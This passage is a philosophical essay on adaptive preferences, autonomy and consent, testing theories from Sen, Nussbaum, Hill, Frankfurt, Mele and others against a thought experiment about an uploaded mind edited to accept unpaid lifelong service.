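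Sen therefore separates a person's well-being from what she perceives as her interest. Well-being depends on what she is able to do and be, such as whether she can eat properly, avoid preventable illness, read, take part in community life and appear in public without shame. An underfed and overworked woman is deprived even if she reports no dissatisfaction. He also separates well-being from agency, which covers a person's success in pursuing her goals, including those that do her no good.

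The evidence for Sen's claim about reporting is mixed. In 2002 he noted that Kerala, the Indian state with the highest literacy and longest lives, reported far more illness than Bihar, where both schooling and medical care were poor. Across India as a whole, however, poorer individuals seem to complain more. Srinivasan and colleagues tested his idea on a 2014 national survey and found that people of lower social and economic status reported worse health. They also cite earlier work by Subramanian and others, in which Indians with no education were about 2.5 times as likely as those with post-secondary education to say they had been sick in the past fifteen days. But in a study of Kerala alone, the highest-spending households were 41% more likely to report illness than the lowest. Deprivation does not reliably make people report less illness, and we should not infer that a person's contentment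 is adapted merely because she is poor. Sen's point about well-being still holds, since it requires only that contentment and deprivation can go together.

The edited copy has no body to feed, so some of the items on Sen's list do not apply to it, but it cannot leave, spend time as it likes or have a life among other people outside the job. If these are losses for Mara's unedited copy, the edited copy's cheerfulness does not show that they are no longer losses. Its wish to serve may still count for something as a goal. Sen separates agency from well-being, so a person can have a good reason to do what makes her worse off, as a nurse working in an epidemic might. But he does not explain how to tell whether a goal installed by an owner deserves the same respect as the nurse's.

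The copy also differs from the widows in what could change its mind. Sen expects schooling, paid work outside the home and political argument to alter how deprived women see their position. The widows expected little partly because they had never seen anything better. The edited copy remembers Mara's flat, her friends and her holidays, so it knows exactly what it is giving up, and a campaigner who explained its rights would tell it nothing new.

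### Judging a life by what it lacks

If people's own reports can mislead, a critic needs another standard. Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who developed Sen's approach, proposed a list of ten central capabilities that a decent society should secure for everyone, up to some minimum. They are life, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of the senses and imagination, emotional attachment, practical reason, affiliation with others, a relationship with other species and nature, play, and control over one's political and material surroundings. Nussbaum gives the example of Jayamma, a woman in Kerala who spent decades carrying bricks at a kiln where only men could move up to better-paid work. Nussbaum thinks Jayamma was wronged, even though she did not protest and seemed to regard the difference as simply how things were.

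The list covers what people are able to do, and they decide whether to do it. A person with plenty of food may choose to fast, which is different from starving. Nussbaum also distinguishes the abilities a person has developed from the conditions she needs to use them. A woman widowed as a child may be capable of love and marriage but live where custom forbids her to remarry.

The original contract fails this standard because a worker who can never leave has no control over her surroundings, whatever she says about it. With an exit clause, the copy would be outwardly free to resign, and it would keep Mara's ability to imagine other lives and reason about them. It could then claim to be like the person who fasts. Whether that claim is right depends on whether someone can have the ability to choose a life that engineers have made sure she will never choose, and a list of capabilities does not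 settle that question.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader, a philosopher who has written about development projects, also judges adaptive preferences by what they do to a person's life. She counts a preference as adaptive in the troubling sense if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, if the person formed it under conditions unfavourable to that flourishing, and if we would not expect her to have formed it under better ones. Khader intends the standard of flourishing to be modest and to emerge from discussion across cultures.

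Khader drops the claim that people with such preferences lack autonomy. That claim is common. Veltman and Piper (2014), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender*, write that an oppressive upbringing can stunt the capacities a person needs to reflect on herself and question social norms. No doubt it sometimes does. But a woman who eats last and least may also run the family's finances shrewdly, outwit a moneylender and fight to keep her daughters in school. Calling her incapable of deciding for herself would be inaccurate, and it would encourage aid workers to decide for her. Khader wants them to treat the preference as a sign that something is wrong with the conditions, to improve the conditions, and to consult the woman about how. (Whether thoroughly servile people can be autonomous is a dispute of its own.)

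Of all these definitions, hers comes closest to fitting the edited copy. A wish to work unpaid for life, with no way out, is inconsistent with almost any idea of flourishing. The copy acquired it on a server where the company controlled everything, which is about as unfavourable as conditions can be. The remaining requirement can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the preference is adaptive if Mara would not have formed it in better conditions, and she surely would not have. On the second, it is adaptive only if the copy would give it up once conditions improved. The copy would not, which counts against calling the preference adaptive. The two readings usually give the same result for human beings, because a preference that hardship produced will often fade when the hardship ends, but they give different results for the edited copy.

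The first reading is better for the copy because it includes where the wish came from. But it makes Khader's definition depend on the history of the preference as well as on the life it leads to, so a critic who relies on it has to say what is wrong with that history. "Unfavourable conditions" covers poverty, bad schooling and brain editing, and only brain editing involves someone deciding what the person would want.

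### Objections to the label

Three objections to the idea of adaptive preferences come from people who think outsiders apply it too freely. The economist Bina Agarwal thinks Sen overstates women's acceptance of their situation. A South Asian woman who defers to her husband in public may privately reject his authority. Women hide savings with neighbours, sell grain behind their husbands' backs and pretend to be ill, and they keep quiet because open defiance is too risky. On Agarwal's view, silence is evidence about what a woman can safely say, so the widows of Singur may have known they were ill and had no reason to tell a visiting official.

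Shulman's loyalty tests could expose an upload that was only pretending, but the edited copy of Mara is assumed to be sincere. An unedited copy might fake cheerful consent if it learned that the company deletes every copy that refuses. Someone who saw only the signing could not tell the two copies apart, so a court would have to rule out fear before it considered editing.

Uma Narayan objects that the label doesn't account for bargains. She describes women of the Pirzada community in Old Delhi who wear the burqa. Many dislike how hot and inconvenient it is, and many also value the modesty and respectability associated with it there. They judge these parts of the practice separately and accept it as a whole. They are neither dupes who have absorbed every rule nor prisoners who obey only under threat. Their options are worse than they should be, but they still make up their own minds. Narayan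 thinks outsiders treat such women unjustly when they see a compromise as a failure of thought.

Her account suggests a test for Mara's copies. Someone who has struck a bargain would take its benefits without its costs if she could. The company could offer the same job again, with a salary and the right to leave. An unedited copy that had signed the harsh contract just so that it would be run would accept the better terms at once. The edited copy might accept them with indifference, or turn down the money because it would rather the company had it. Either way, it is not putting up with unpaid service for the sake of something else. Narayan's defence of the women who compromise is a good one, but it does not extend to the edited copy, because its signature was not a compromise between what Mara wanted and what was available.

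The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes raises a more difficult objection, from disability. Many disabled people say that they are happy and would not choose to be otherwise. Sceptics discount what they say on the grounds that they have adapted. Barnes points out that this reply assumes what it needs to prove. Unless there is independent reason to think disability makes a life worse, satisfaction with being disabled is no more suspicious than satisfaction with being gay or being a woman, which a prejudiced society might also tell people to regret. If the label "adapted" is applied loosely, it can be used to dismiss whatever a minority says about its own life.

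The edited copy could make the same complaint. It says its life is good, and people who think its life is bad tell it that its opinion does not count because of how it came to hold it. The fact that somebody wronged the copy by editing it is not enough on its own to discredit that opinion. Suppose a drunk driver injures a man, who then spends ten years using a wheelchair and comes to think his life is better than it was before. The driver wronged him, but that does not discredit the man's opinion, and it would be insulting to tell him that he is only saying what the accident made him say.

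The driver damaged the man's spine, but the man reached his opinion by living with the result, talking to other people and comparing his life with the one he had before. He could have come to a different opinion, as some people in his position do. The engineers gave the copy its opinion before it had done a day's work, and they would have edited it again if it had reached a different one. So it is possible to take disabled people at their word, as Barnes asks, and still doubt the copy. The doubt has to be based on how the engineers worked. If it were based on the oddness of the life the copy prefers, it would also apply to the volunteer who has always liked serving.

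### What better options would reveal

The idea of an adaptive preference is useful in Mara's case even though the copy's wish is not a clear example of one. It shows that the copy's contentment doesn't prove it has lost nothing, an inference the company would like everyone to make without noticing. It also draws attention to people and uploads whom nobody has edited. A law that only banned editing would still let owners keep ordinary copies in empty offices until, like the fox, they stopped wanting what they couldn't have.

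With uploads, one could run the comparison that Elster could only imagine. An inspector could take the saved state of a contented worker, restart it somewhere with money, company and other jobs on offer, and see what it wanted after a year. If a copy that had spent twenty years in the office soon lost its taste for unpaid work, the inspector would have good evidence that its earlier agreement was an adaptation to its circumstances. If the copy still wanted to go back to work, the inspector would need the record of how it was made, because a natural volunteer and a carefully edited copy would both want that.

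## The deferential wife and the contented slave

Isaiah Berlin's 1958 essay *Two Concepts of Liberty* examines the idea that a person is free if he can do what he wishes. If that were true, someone with few options could become free by wanting less, and somebody else could free him by making him want less. Berlin imagines a tyrant who conditions his subjects until they lose their old wishes and embrace the life he has designed for them. On this definition, the tyrant has freed them. Berlin thinks the tyrant has produced the opposite of political freedom, however free his subjects feel.

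Philosophers have since made the same complaint against theories of welfare and autonomy. In what is known as the happy slave objection, they argue that a theory must be wrong if it implies that a contented slave lacks nothing.

A theory of freedom can handle the contented slave fairly easily by counting the options he has, whether or not he wants them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes this as how many doors are open to him. The tyrant's subjects have few open doors, and so would the edited copy of Mara once it had signed. But a woman who enters a convent gives up most of her options too, and few people would say she cannot have consented. To judge whether the copy's signature counts as consent, we need to know what makes a choice a person's own, which is the subject of theories of autonomy.

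Berlin also gives a Kantian objection to the tyrant's methods. People decide for themselves what is worth pursuing, so anyone who shapes them to his own pattern by conditioning or thought control treats them as raw material. That is a good reason to condemn Mara's engineers, but the copy's later choices could still be its own, because a person can make real choices with a character that somebody else had no right to give her.

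### A wife who is proud to serve

The standard example of contented service comes from a 1973 essay on servility by the philosopher Thomas Hill. Hill describes a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and has sex whenever he is in the mood. She willingly moves to another city when he finds a more attractive job there, and counts her own friendships as unimportant. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She does not do this in return for favours. She agrees that women are at least the equals of men, but thinks a wife's proper role is to serve her family and is proud of doing it well.

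Hill argued that the deferential wife is servile, not that she is secretly unhappy. In his view, a servile person either misunderstands her moral rights or cares too little about them. He thought servility was wrong for a broadly Kantian reason. Morality gives everyone equal basic rights, and a person who respects morality will respect her own rights as well as other people's. The wife might reply that she knows her rights and has waived them. Hill answered that a waiver counts only if the person understands what she is giving up and takes it seriously, and he suggested that nobody can waive the right to a certain minimum of respect.

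The edited copy could know its rights well enough to recite the law against forced labour and explain why other people need it. The engineers changed only how much its own rights matter to it, and caring too little about them is one of the two faults Hill describes. His account therefore gives a reason to doubt the copy's waiver. But Hill treats servility as a failure to meet a duty that people owe themselves, and it is odd to accuse the copy of that, since the engineers removed the self-respect that had led Mara to refuse.

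Hill was writing about self-respect, but other philosophers adopted his example as a test for theories of autonomy. Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, points out that the test unrealistically assumes that the husband doesn't threaten his wife, that divorce wouldn't ruin her, and that she isn't making the best of poor options. Garnett thinks most women who commit themselves to unequal relationships probably are making the best of poor options. Their problem, like that of someone who hands her purse to a mugger, lies in the world outside them. The philosophical puzzle concerns a woman who would still choose to defer if every outside pressure disappeared. The edited copy fits the puzzle better than any real wife does, since a company that can edit a mind doesn't need to threaten it.

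### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that the answer depends on how a person's desires relate to one another. People have first-order desires for things, such as a drug, and second-order desires about their own desires. Two addicts may both crave a drug and take it, but one hates his craving and wishes it didn't control him, while the other would not give it up if he could. Frankfurt thought the first addict acts on a force that is not truly his own, while the second has made the craving his own by endorsing it.

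Critics asked why a second-order desire should determine what the person really wants, since it is only one more desire and might need the support of a third. Frankfurt later answered that the series can stop when the person is satisfied with what she wants, with no restless wish to change it. Hill's deferential wife can meet this condition. She wants to please her husband, is glad to be a woman who wants that, and has no conflicting desire.

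Gerald Dworkin described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. His theory, like Frankfurt's, is procedural, meaning that a choice is autonomous if the person formed or endorsed it in the right way, whatever she chose. Dworkin accepted that "the autonomous person can be a tyrant or a slave," and he imagined someone who defines himself as a slave and endorses the attitudes that go with it. He reasoned that if autonomy required people to keep their independence, then anyone who made a binding promise, joined an army or let love limit her plans would to that extent be less autonomous. He preferred to treat independence as one thing an autonomous person might or might not value.

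If endorsement is enough, the edited copy is autonomous, since it approves of its wish to serve. Frankfurt accepted that a manipulated person could meet his conditions. Most procedural theorists want more than endorsement. Dworkin once required that manipulation or deception not shape the person's reflection. Walsh, in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, describes two later versions of this requirement. Marilyn Friedman requires self-reflection that manipulation and deception have not distorted. She thinks a woman who chooses submission after such reflection is autonomous, though less so than a woman who chooses to run her own life. John Christman requires that the person would not, on reflection, feel alienated from her choice or from how she came to make it, and that the choice not merely mirror outside forces.

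The edited copy is glad of the editing, so it doesn't feel alienated. If it fails these tests, it fails because of the clauses about manipulation and outside forces, which concern how the copy acquired its present attitudes. Those clauses need some defence, since upbringing shapes so much of anyone's outlook.

### Theories that rule out servitude

Many feminist philosophers thought procedural accounts too readily counted the deferential wife as autonomous. They proposed substantive accounts, on which the content of some choices counts against autonomy, however the person came to make them.

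Garnett explains why both sides face a problem. If autonomy is government by a person's real self, then servile values can belong to that self, because human psychology is so flexible that a person could identify most deeply with almost any value. With uploads, the company could engineer this, making service as central to the copy as it liked. If autonomy is something other than government by the real self, a theorist has to explain why people with bad values fail to govern themselves. Countries can govern themselves badly, and it isn't obvious why people can't.

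Natalie Stoljar argued in 2000 that a preference is not autonomous if it rests on a false and oppressive norm, even if the person reasoned carefully. Daventry (2020), in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*, applies this theory to Hill's deferential wife, who would not be autonomous because her conduct depends on the false idea that a woman's worth lies in pleasing men. This plausibly describes many real marriages, though Garnett would ask why acting on a false belief should mean that someone else is in charge.

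The theory is hard to apply to Mara. A crude editor might make the copy believe that uploads are inferior beings who ought to serve humans, and Stoljar could then object to that belief. A more careful editor would leave Mara's beliefs about equality in place and make the copy love the work and care about nothing else. The copy would not be acting on a false norm, or at least not one that anybody could identify. Stoljar could reply that nobody signs away her whole life without undervaluing herself. But then Stoljar would be inferring the false norm from the choice, so the norm would no longer explain what was wrong with the choice.

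Paul Benson has moved towards a weaker condition. In *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy* (2011), he holds that people may lack autonomy if they do not regard themselves as competent to answer for their conduct, or as worthy of doing so. One example would be a woman whose husband has convinced her that she is going mad. Benson calls his theory weakly substantive because it requires only this attitude towards oneself. People may hold illiberal views about their own worth, or live in very unequal relationships, and still be autonomous. In 2000, Sigurdur Kristinsson also defended a weakly substantive account against the complete neutrality of Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman.

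Conditions this weak will rule out consent from people whose confidence somebody has broken. They are unlikely to rule out the edited copy's consent, because the company has no reason to break its confidence. A worker who trusts its own judgement is more useful, and the copy could defend its signature as confidently as Mara refused.

Marina Oshana's account depends much less on what is in the person's mind. As Veltman and Piper summarise views of this kind, autonomy requires control over one's circumstances, a range of worthwhile options, and freedom from subordination to other people's dictates. One of Oshana's examples is a woman who has sincerely accepted the subordinate life that the Taliban prescribe. Oshana can deny that she is autonomous without finding a flaw in her reasoning, because other people decide how she lives and her approval doesn't change that. The same is true of a contented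 slave.

Oshana's account avoids the trouble with the real self and gives a clear verdict on the edited copy's life under the contract. It is less helpful on whether her signature counts as consent. Both copies depended on the company from the start, so if a person without control could make no decision of her own, we would have to disregard the unedited copy's refusal too. Oshana's supporters could reasonably say that consent demands more than refusal does. People often treat a frightened employee's "no" as final and her "yes" as doubtful. But then no upload could consent to anything while the company controlled its servers, even a fair job at a good salary.

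### Answering for a commitment

Andrea Westlund looks for a condition on autonomy that excludes some deferential people without excluding deference itself. On her theory, an autonomous person is disposed to hold herself answerable to people with different views for her commitments. She compares two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One is ready to consider and answer her critics' questions, even though they do not persuade her, while the other is not. Westlund counts only the first as autonomous. The second resembles a deeply deferential wife who, when asked why she defers to her husband, can only repeat what he thinks. The wife has no reason for deferring that is not itself deferential.

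John Christman, in the same symposium as Benson, doubts that the test has much to do with relations between people. If its purpose is to make sure someone has thought through her values, a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions. He also thinks it measures competence and is little evidence of whether the values are hers, since a person may answer every question and come back to the values she started with. Natalie Stoljar adds that both fundamentalist women regard their faith as essential to who they are, and that many oppressed women never get the schooling or open debate that would teach them to answer critics. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund says she was never strongly tempted by the idea of a true self. She uses the language of ownership because it suggests that a person is answerable for the motives she acts on.

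This is a better test for an upload than a search for its true self, because an examiner could carry it out. The edited copy would probably do well. It remembers Mara's reasons for refusing, so it has had more practice with the case against the contract than most volunteers have. If asked why it will work for nothing, it could say that it finds the work absorbing and has no use for money.

But a person may be willing to discuss a commitment even if no discussion could change it. An examiner could test for this by telling the copy that its work will help the company cheat pensioners, which Mara would have found disgusting. If the copy objects, its commitment responds to reasons. If it calmly finds a justification, and finds another for whatever the examiner tells it next, its answers may have nothing to do with why it serves. Garnett describes people like this, who can always give a reason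 for doing what someone else wants but are really following that person's wishes.

The test would expose some badly edited copies, though it would miss one that the engineers had left free to quit over fraud or cruelty but not over pay, hours or the length of the contract. A fixed commitment also doesn't show that anyone has interfered with a person's mind, since most people have a few commitments that no argument would shift. A mother may listen to the case for giving up her child and never come close to agreeing.

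### The charge of disrespect

Friedman, Christman, Benson and Diana Meyers object that the more demanding theories disrespect the people they exclude. Friedman argues that if a neutral theory and a substantive one are about equally convincing, we should prefer the neutral one because it will lead us to respect more people. Christman thinks that if a competent woman has accepted a subservient position after sincere religious reflection, saying she is not autonomous comes close to silencing her. The worry has a historical basis, since Western cultures long associated autonomy with a few successful white men.

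Daventry thinks the objection is confused. If the objection is that a theory disrespects people by failing to recognise autonomy they have, it assumes that the theory is wrong, which is what it was meant to show. Otherwise, its supporters must identify a group that we ought to call autonomous before we know what autonomy is. The usual candidates are people who feel in charge of their lives, who can reflect on what they do, and who belong to an oppressed group. But nobody thinks a moral theory is disrespectful merely because it implies that someone who believes she is good has acted wrongly. Daventry also distinguishes thinking well of a person from giving her proper weight in one's decisions, and concludes that substantive theories need not deny people either kind of respect.

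James Rocha, who also wrote for the symposium on Westlund, suggests in reply that we owe respect to people who are capable of autonomy, whether or not they have achieved it. Someone who has absorbed a racist view of her own people is still entitled to argument, and it would be wrong to coerce or brainwash her out of that view. Rocha adds that a theory that counts her as fully autonomous makes it hard to say what racism has done to her.

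The edited copy could fairly accuse a court of disrespect if a judge declared that the copy did not consent and then ordered technicians to put Mara's old values back. The copy would lose its whole outlook to an edit it had begged them not to make, and the judge would have repeated what the company did. Rocha's principle forbids this, but it does not stop the judge from refusing to enforce the contract. That refusal would not silence the copy, which could still go to work the next morning if it wished. The company would lose only the power to keep it there.

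The charge is a good warning about what people may do after they decide that somebody lacks autonomy, but it gives little help in choosing a theory. In Mara's case, it also leaves out the unedited copy, whose considered refusal deserves respect too.

### Mill on selling oneself

John Stuart Mill thought the law should leave adults alone unless they harm others, but he approved of its refusal to recognise contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery. Sneddon (2001), in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, quotes his argument from *On Liberty*. We leave people free to choose because a person's voluntary choice is evidence that he finds what he chose desirable, or at least bearable, and because he will usually look after his own good best. A man who sells himself uses one free choice to give up all later ones, which defeats the purpose of leaving him free. Mill concludes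 that freedom can't include the freedom to give it away.

Mill's argument does not depend on any defect in the man's decision. Suppose the volunteer who has always liked serving also has good alternatives. Mill would still refuse to enforce the contract, because the volunteer, too, would have no choices left after this one. Since the argument applies even when consent is perfect, we cannot use it to determine whether the edited copy's consent was imperfect.

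Dworkin could therefore say, without contradicting himself, that a slave may be autonomous and that the law should not recognise slave contracts. In a 1972 essay on paternalism, he drew from Mill the principle that others may override a person's choice for his own good only to preserve a wider range of freedom for him. He thought the same principle could support laws on seat belts and motorcycle helmets. Sneddon thinks this emphasis is misplaced, since people value freedom mainly as a means to autonomy. He distinguishes shallow autonomy, which is making a particular choice that fits one's higher-order desires, from deep autonomy, which is being a person who rules herself. He argues that the law may limit shallow autonomy to protect deep autonomy when the two conflict. The volunteer has shallow autonomy when he signs, but he gives up his deep autonomy by signing.

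An exit clause would remove most of Mill's objection to slave contracts. A worker who may leave on any day, and stays, goes on making choices, and Mill thought that voluntarily staying in a position gave some reason to presume it was good for the person. The company could presume the same of the edited copy, but only weakly, because the copy's staying, like its signature, would mostly be evidence of the engineers' skill. Mill's objection to slave contracts applies equally to the copy and the volunteer, but his reason for trusting people's choices applies mainly to the volunteer.

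### Where the volunteer and the edited copy part

If the company ran an unedited upload of the volunteer alongside Mara's edited copy, and both gladly signed the original contract and could explain why, their signatures would have the same standing on most of the theories so far. Berlin would regard both as unfree once they had signed, Hill would call both servile, and Frankfurt would call both autonomous. Stoljar, Benson and Kristinsson would have to examine each upload's beliefs about its own worth and competence, which the engineers could make match. Oshana would say that neither runs its own life. Westlund would count both as autonomous if both could answer their critics. These philosophers judge the signer's present mind or situation, and a careful editor could make the edited copy match the unedited one in both.

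Dworkin, Friedman and Christman could separate the two because they exclude manipulation or outside control. Garnett's theory also separates them, though he developed it to explain the case of the wife. He sets aside the real self and asks whether somebody else is ruling the person. In his definition of practical deference, B defers to A if B is disposed to treat A's wanting something, whatever it is, as an especially weighty reason in itself for bringing it about. Hill's wife treats her husband's wishes this way. A robbery victim treats the robber's wishes the same way, since she has an equally strong reason to hand over her money or stand on one leg, whichever the robber demands. The victim has that reason because of the robber's threat, whereas the wife supplies it herself.

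Deference differs from following expert advice, because a patient acts on her doctor's judgement about her health, not on what the doctor wants. It also differs from love. A devoted wife cares about her husband's interests and may refuse to buy him cigarettes, but a deferential wife will buy them because he wants them. If a devoted wife gets nothing in return, the marriage may be unjust, though Garnett does not think she lacks autonomy. He also notes that two people can be devoted to each other but cannot defer to each other in everything, because each would be waiting for the other to want something.

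Whether the edited copy defers therefore depends on which wish the engineers gave it. They might make it love one kind of work, as Mara might have loved gardening, and then it would protest if given different work. They might make it care about the company's good, and then it would argue with foolish orders. Or they might make it want whatever the company wants. The company has a strong commercial reason to choose this third option, because the contract sets no limit on the tasks and the company's needs will change. A copy made that way is under the company's rule in Garnett's sense, however happy it is. The volunteer's copy may be too, if he enjoys obeying itself.

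Garnett allows that a person can choose such a life autonomously. A woman who has always wanted to be a soldier may enlist freely and then live under orders she cannot refuse. She has second-order autonomy because she chose that way of life, but lacks first-order autonomy within it. Garnett thinks the same is true of Hill's wife, provided nobody coerced her. He denies that the people who taught her to be deferential were ruling her when she chose, because they may have passed on those values in the same way as all her others. He also notes that the morality of consent concerns whether someone gave it autonomously, not whether the life she agreed to is self-authored. The volunteer could therefore give valid consent to a life with very little autonomy in it.

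Garnett's reason for clearing the wife's teachers does not clear Mara's engineers. The engineers installed a single wish, the wish to serve, in a mind that had rejected the contract, to get a signature for the company that employed them, whereas a parent passes on that wish along with everything else they believe. So in a plain sense the company was already ruling the copy when the copy signed. But this argument depends on someone ruling the copy. If a storage fault had given a copy of Mara the same wish, nobody would have ruled it, and Garnett's theory would offer no reason to doubt its signature.

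## Ann, Beth and the loyalty implant

Either a storage fault or a team of engineers could give a copy of Mara exactly the same desire. Whether the cause matters is part of a dispute philosophers have had since the 1990s, mostly about when people deserve praise or blame. Their examples are people whose values somebody replaces overnight, and few other cases in philosophy resemble editing an uploaded mind so closely.

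The best-known pair comes from Alfred Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann does philosophy twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute of it. Beth, an equally talented colleague, cares about many things more than philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of critical thought. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and then brainwashers, who give Beth Ann's ranking of values and remove all her competing values. In *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, Cyr has Beth stay late at the office to review a journal manuscript, which she would not have done before the brainwashing.

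Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, calls a theory internalist if it looks only at the state of a person's mind when she acts, and externalist if it also matters how she came to be in that state. Ann and Beth make trouble for internalists about autonomy as well as responsibility:

1. Suppose that whether a person governs herself depends only on the state of her mind at the time.
2. After the brainwashing, Beth's mind matches Ann's in every relevant respect. Both women put philosophy first, approve of putting it first and reason well about how to pursue it.
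3. So if Ann governs herself when she works late, Beth does too.
4. But Beth doesn't. The dean's team threw out values she had worked out for herself and put in others without asking her.
5. So the supposition is false, and a person's history makes a difference.

Step 4 relies on the reader's judgement about the case, so someone who doesn't share that judgement can reject the argument there. Those who do share it think of autonomy as something like a sunburn or a genuine dollar bill, two comparisons from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two patches of red skin may look identical, but only the one caused by the sun is a sunburn.

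The volunteer who has always liked serving corresponds to Ann, and the edited copy to Beth. The copy's case is more troubling than Beth's, because nobody had asked Beth whether she would like longer hours, whereas the company had asked an unedited Mara about the contract and got an answer.

### Values a person cannot shed

Everyone's values have a history, so an externalist still has to say which histories are bad. In *Autonomous Agents*, Mele answers with two ideas. The first is bypassing, in which a value enters a person's mind without going through her capacities for control over her mental life. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, list the capacities to critically assess, endorse and sustain one's values. The second idea is that some values are unsheddable. Very roughly, Mele counts a value as unsheddable for a person over some stretch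 of time if she can neither get rid of it nor weaken it much during that time.

Neither being unable to give up a value nor bypassing is enough to undermine responsibility on its own. Ann may be unable to stop loving philosophy, and when Martin Luther said he could not do otherwise than protest, nobody concluded that the protest wasn't his. Some bypassing is harmless too. In Mele's example, Carl has given up snacks for six months. He usually has a couple of moderate urges a day and gives in on about one day in ten. Cyr agrees with Mele that if a prankster flashes a subliminal message that gives Carl one more urge of the usual strength, and Carl eats the snack, he is as responsible for it as for any other.

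Under Mele's 1995 condition, a person does not hold a value autonomously if she got it through bypassing, the bypassing left her practically unable to shed it, she did not arrange the bypassing herself, and none of her other values, past or present, would support it. Values that somebody installed in the same way don't count as support. Because the bypassing must not be her own arrangement, the condition doesn't rule out the autonomy of a smoker who hires a hypnotist. *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen 2025) includes a short form of the condition in its description of an agent, possibly an alien or a robot, that would clearly be autonomous, so the condition doesn't depend on having a biological brain.

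The edited copy meets nearly all of this condition. The engineers gave it no reasons, Mara didn't arrange the editing, and nothing in her earlier outlook supported a life of unpaid service. The copy's approval of the wish also came from the engineers, so it doesn't count as support. The company's best chance of avoiding the condition is the requirement that the value be unsheddable, because its engineers could install a wish that the copy could give up if it tried, and leave it with no reason to try.

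Mele now defends a longer condition for moral responsibility, which closes much of this gap. Under it, a person is not responsible for an action if four things are true. First, for years her values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing. Second, she was responsible for having those values. Third, manipulators then suddenly transformed them without her consent, so that the action attracted her. Fourth, the change left her either unable to do otherwise, as Luther claimed to be, or able to do otherwise only through values that the manipulators had also implanted.

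Mara may not meet the part of Mele's condition about desires, since even an unedited copy might be briefly tempted to sign on a bad evening. This matters little, because the condition is only sufficient, and someone who narrowly misses it may still lack responsibility for other reasons. A harder question is whether the edited copy has the kind of past the condition requires. Mele imagines cloned bodies that lie unconscious until technicians give each one the complete psychology of an actual person, including false memories. He calls them minutelings because each wakes and lives for at most a minute. He thinks a minuteling is probably a different person from the one whose psychology it received, and he does not know whether it is responsible for the one decision it has time to make.

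If the edited copy is still Mara, it is in Beth's position. If it is a new person with Mara's memories, it is closer to a minuteling, and it never had old values for anyone to take away. The condition then does not settle the case. The company might prefer this second description, but if it says it has made a new person, it can no longer present the signature as Mara's change of heart.

### Frankfurt and the killer's values

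Harry Frankfurt would reject step 4. His theory of desires about desires counts a contented addict as acting on his own will. If someone does a thing because he wants to, and is wholeheartedly behind the want, then for his responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way." Mele quotes this from a 2002 reply, in which Frankfurt adds that the person's attitudes must be fairly well integrated. That would rule out a clumsy edit, but not the clean one that Mara's example assumes. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, quotes a stronger passage from the same reply. Frankfurt writes there that if a manipulator succeeds in giving someone an entirely new character, that person is responsible for what she does from it. He thinks that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it doesn't matter whether the causes are natural or planned.

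Mele's later cases make Frankfurt's position more uncomfortable. Chuck enjoys killing people. As a boy he tortured animals with some misgivings, and he deliberately rid himself of those misgivings. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants Chuck's, leaving her memories alone. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill George, a neighbour she has always found unpleasant. When she thinks it over, she finds that the wish fits her other values perfectly and sees no good reason to resist it, provided she can get away with the killing. That afternoon she kills him. Frankfurt has to say that Sally is responsible for George's death in the same way as Chuck is for the deaths of his victims, which many people find very hard to accept.

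Some philosophers do accept it. Cyr quotes Manuel Vargas on a version of the story in which Beth has evil values for a single day. Vargas thinks she really is responsible for what she does that day, however she came to be that way. David Brink describes a woman, Fig, whose psychosis leaves her unable to respond to reasons. Someone restores that ability through an intervention that bypasses her agency, and she then kills Professor Plum. Brink holds her fully responsible. His example shows that bypassing can give a person capacities as well as take values away. If Mara's scan had been damaged and engineers had repaired it, nobody would discount her later choices because of the repair.

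Cyr takes a middle position, arguing that a person's history can reduce her responsibility but not eliminate it. He holds that control comes in degrees, just as an expert archer has more of it than a beginner, and that people have less control over an action if they had no say in the character it came from. Beth is therefore somewhat responsible for reviewing the manuscript, but less than Ann would be. He points to how film audiences soften towards a villain after learning about the villain's childhood.

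This middle view is attractive, but it does little to support the company's case. If the copy's signature is its own only to a small degree, that might be enough for an afternoon of filing, but not for a lifetime of unpaid service.

Responsibility and consent also differ in what the manipulator gains. The psychologists who altered Sally gain no right over anybody if a court decides that the killing was hers, whereas the company would gain a lifetime of free labour if a court decided that the copy's consent was its own. Someone could therefore agree with Frankfurt about Sally and still refuse to let the company rely on a will that it had made for the purpose, much as courts refuse to let a swindler enforce a contract he got by lying. But that refusal would rest on what the company did, and would not show any fault in the copy's will.

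### The manipulator or the method

De Marco and Cyr divide explanations of why Sally is excused into two families. According to bypassing views, she is excused because she acquired her new values in a way that avoided her own powers of judgement, while according to manipulator-focused views, it is because she is subject to somebody else's will.

The two families give the same answer about the edited copy but may disagree about the one with the storage fault. De Marco and Cyr describe a human counterpart to the faulty copy, Natalie, who was as sweet as Sally until a freak natural event changed her. Nobody planned the change, so a manipulator-focused theorist must either find another reason to excuse Natalie or blame her. Critics usually treat cases like hers as the main problem for manipulator-focused views, but Xiaofei Liu has argued that they are instead a problem for bypassing views. In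 *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, De Marco replies to Liu and concludes that a bypassing theorist has no reason to change sides.

Bypassing views have their own difficult case, the sudden convert. Cyr, following Marcela Herdova, imagines a despicable man who suddenly acquires new values and does a good deed. If he had no more control over his change than Beth had over hers, anyone who denies Beth any responsibility must also deny him any credit. Cyr would rather give him some. A bypassing theorist could reply that conversions usually involve the convert's own thinking, as when a man who has been ashamed for years changes after one sermon. That seems true of many conversions, though perhaps not all.

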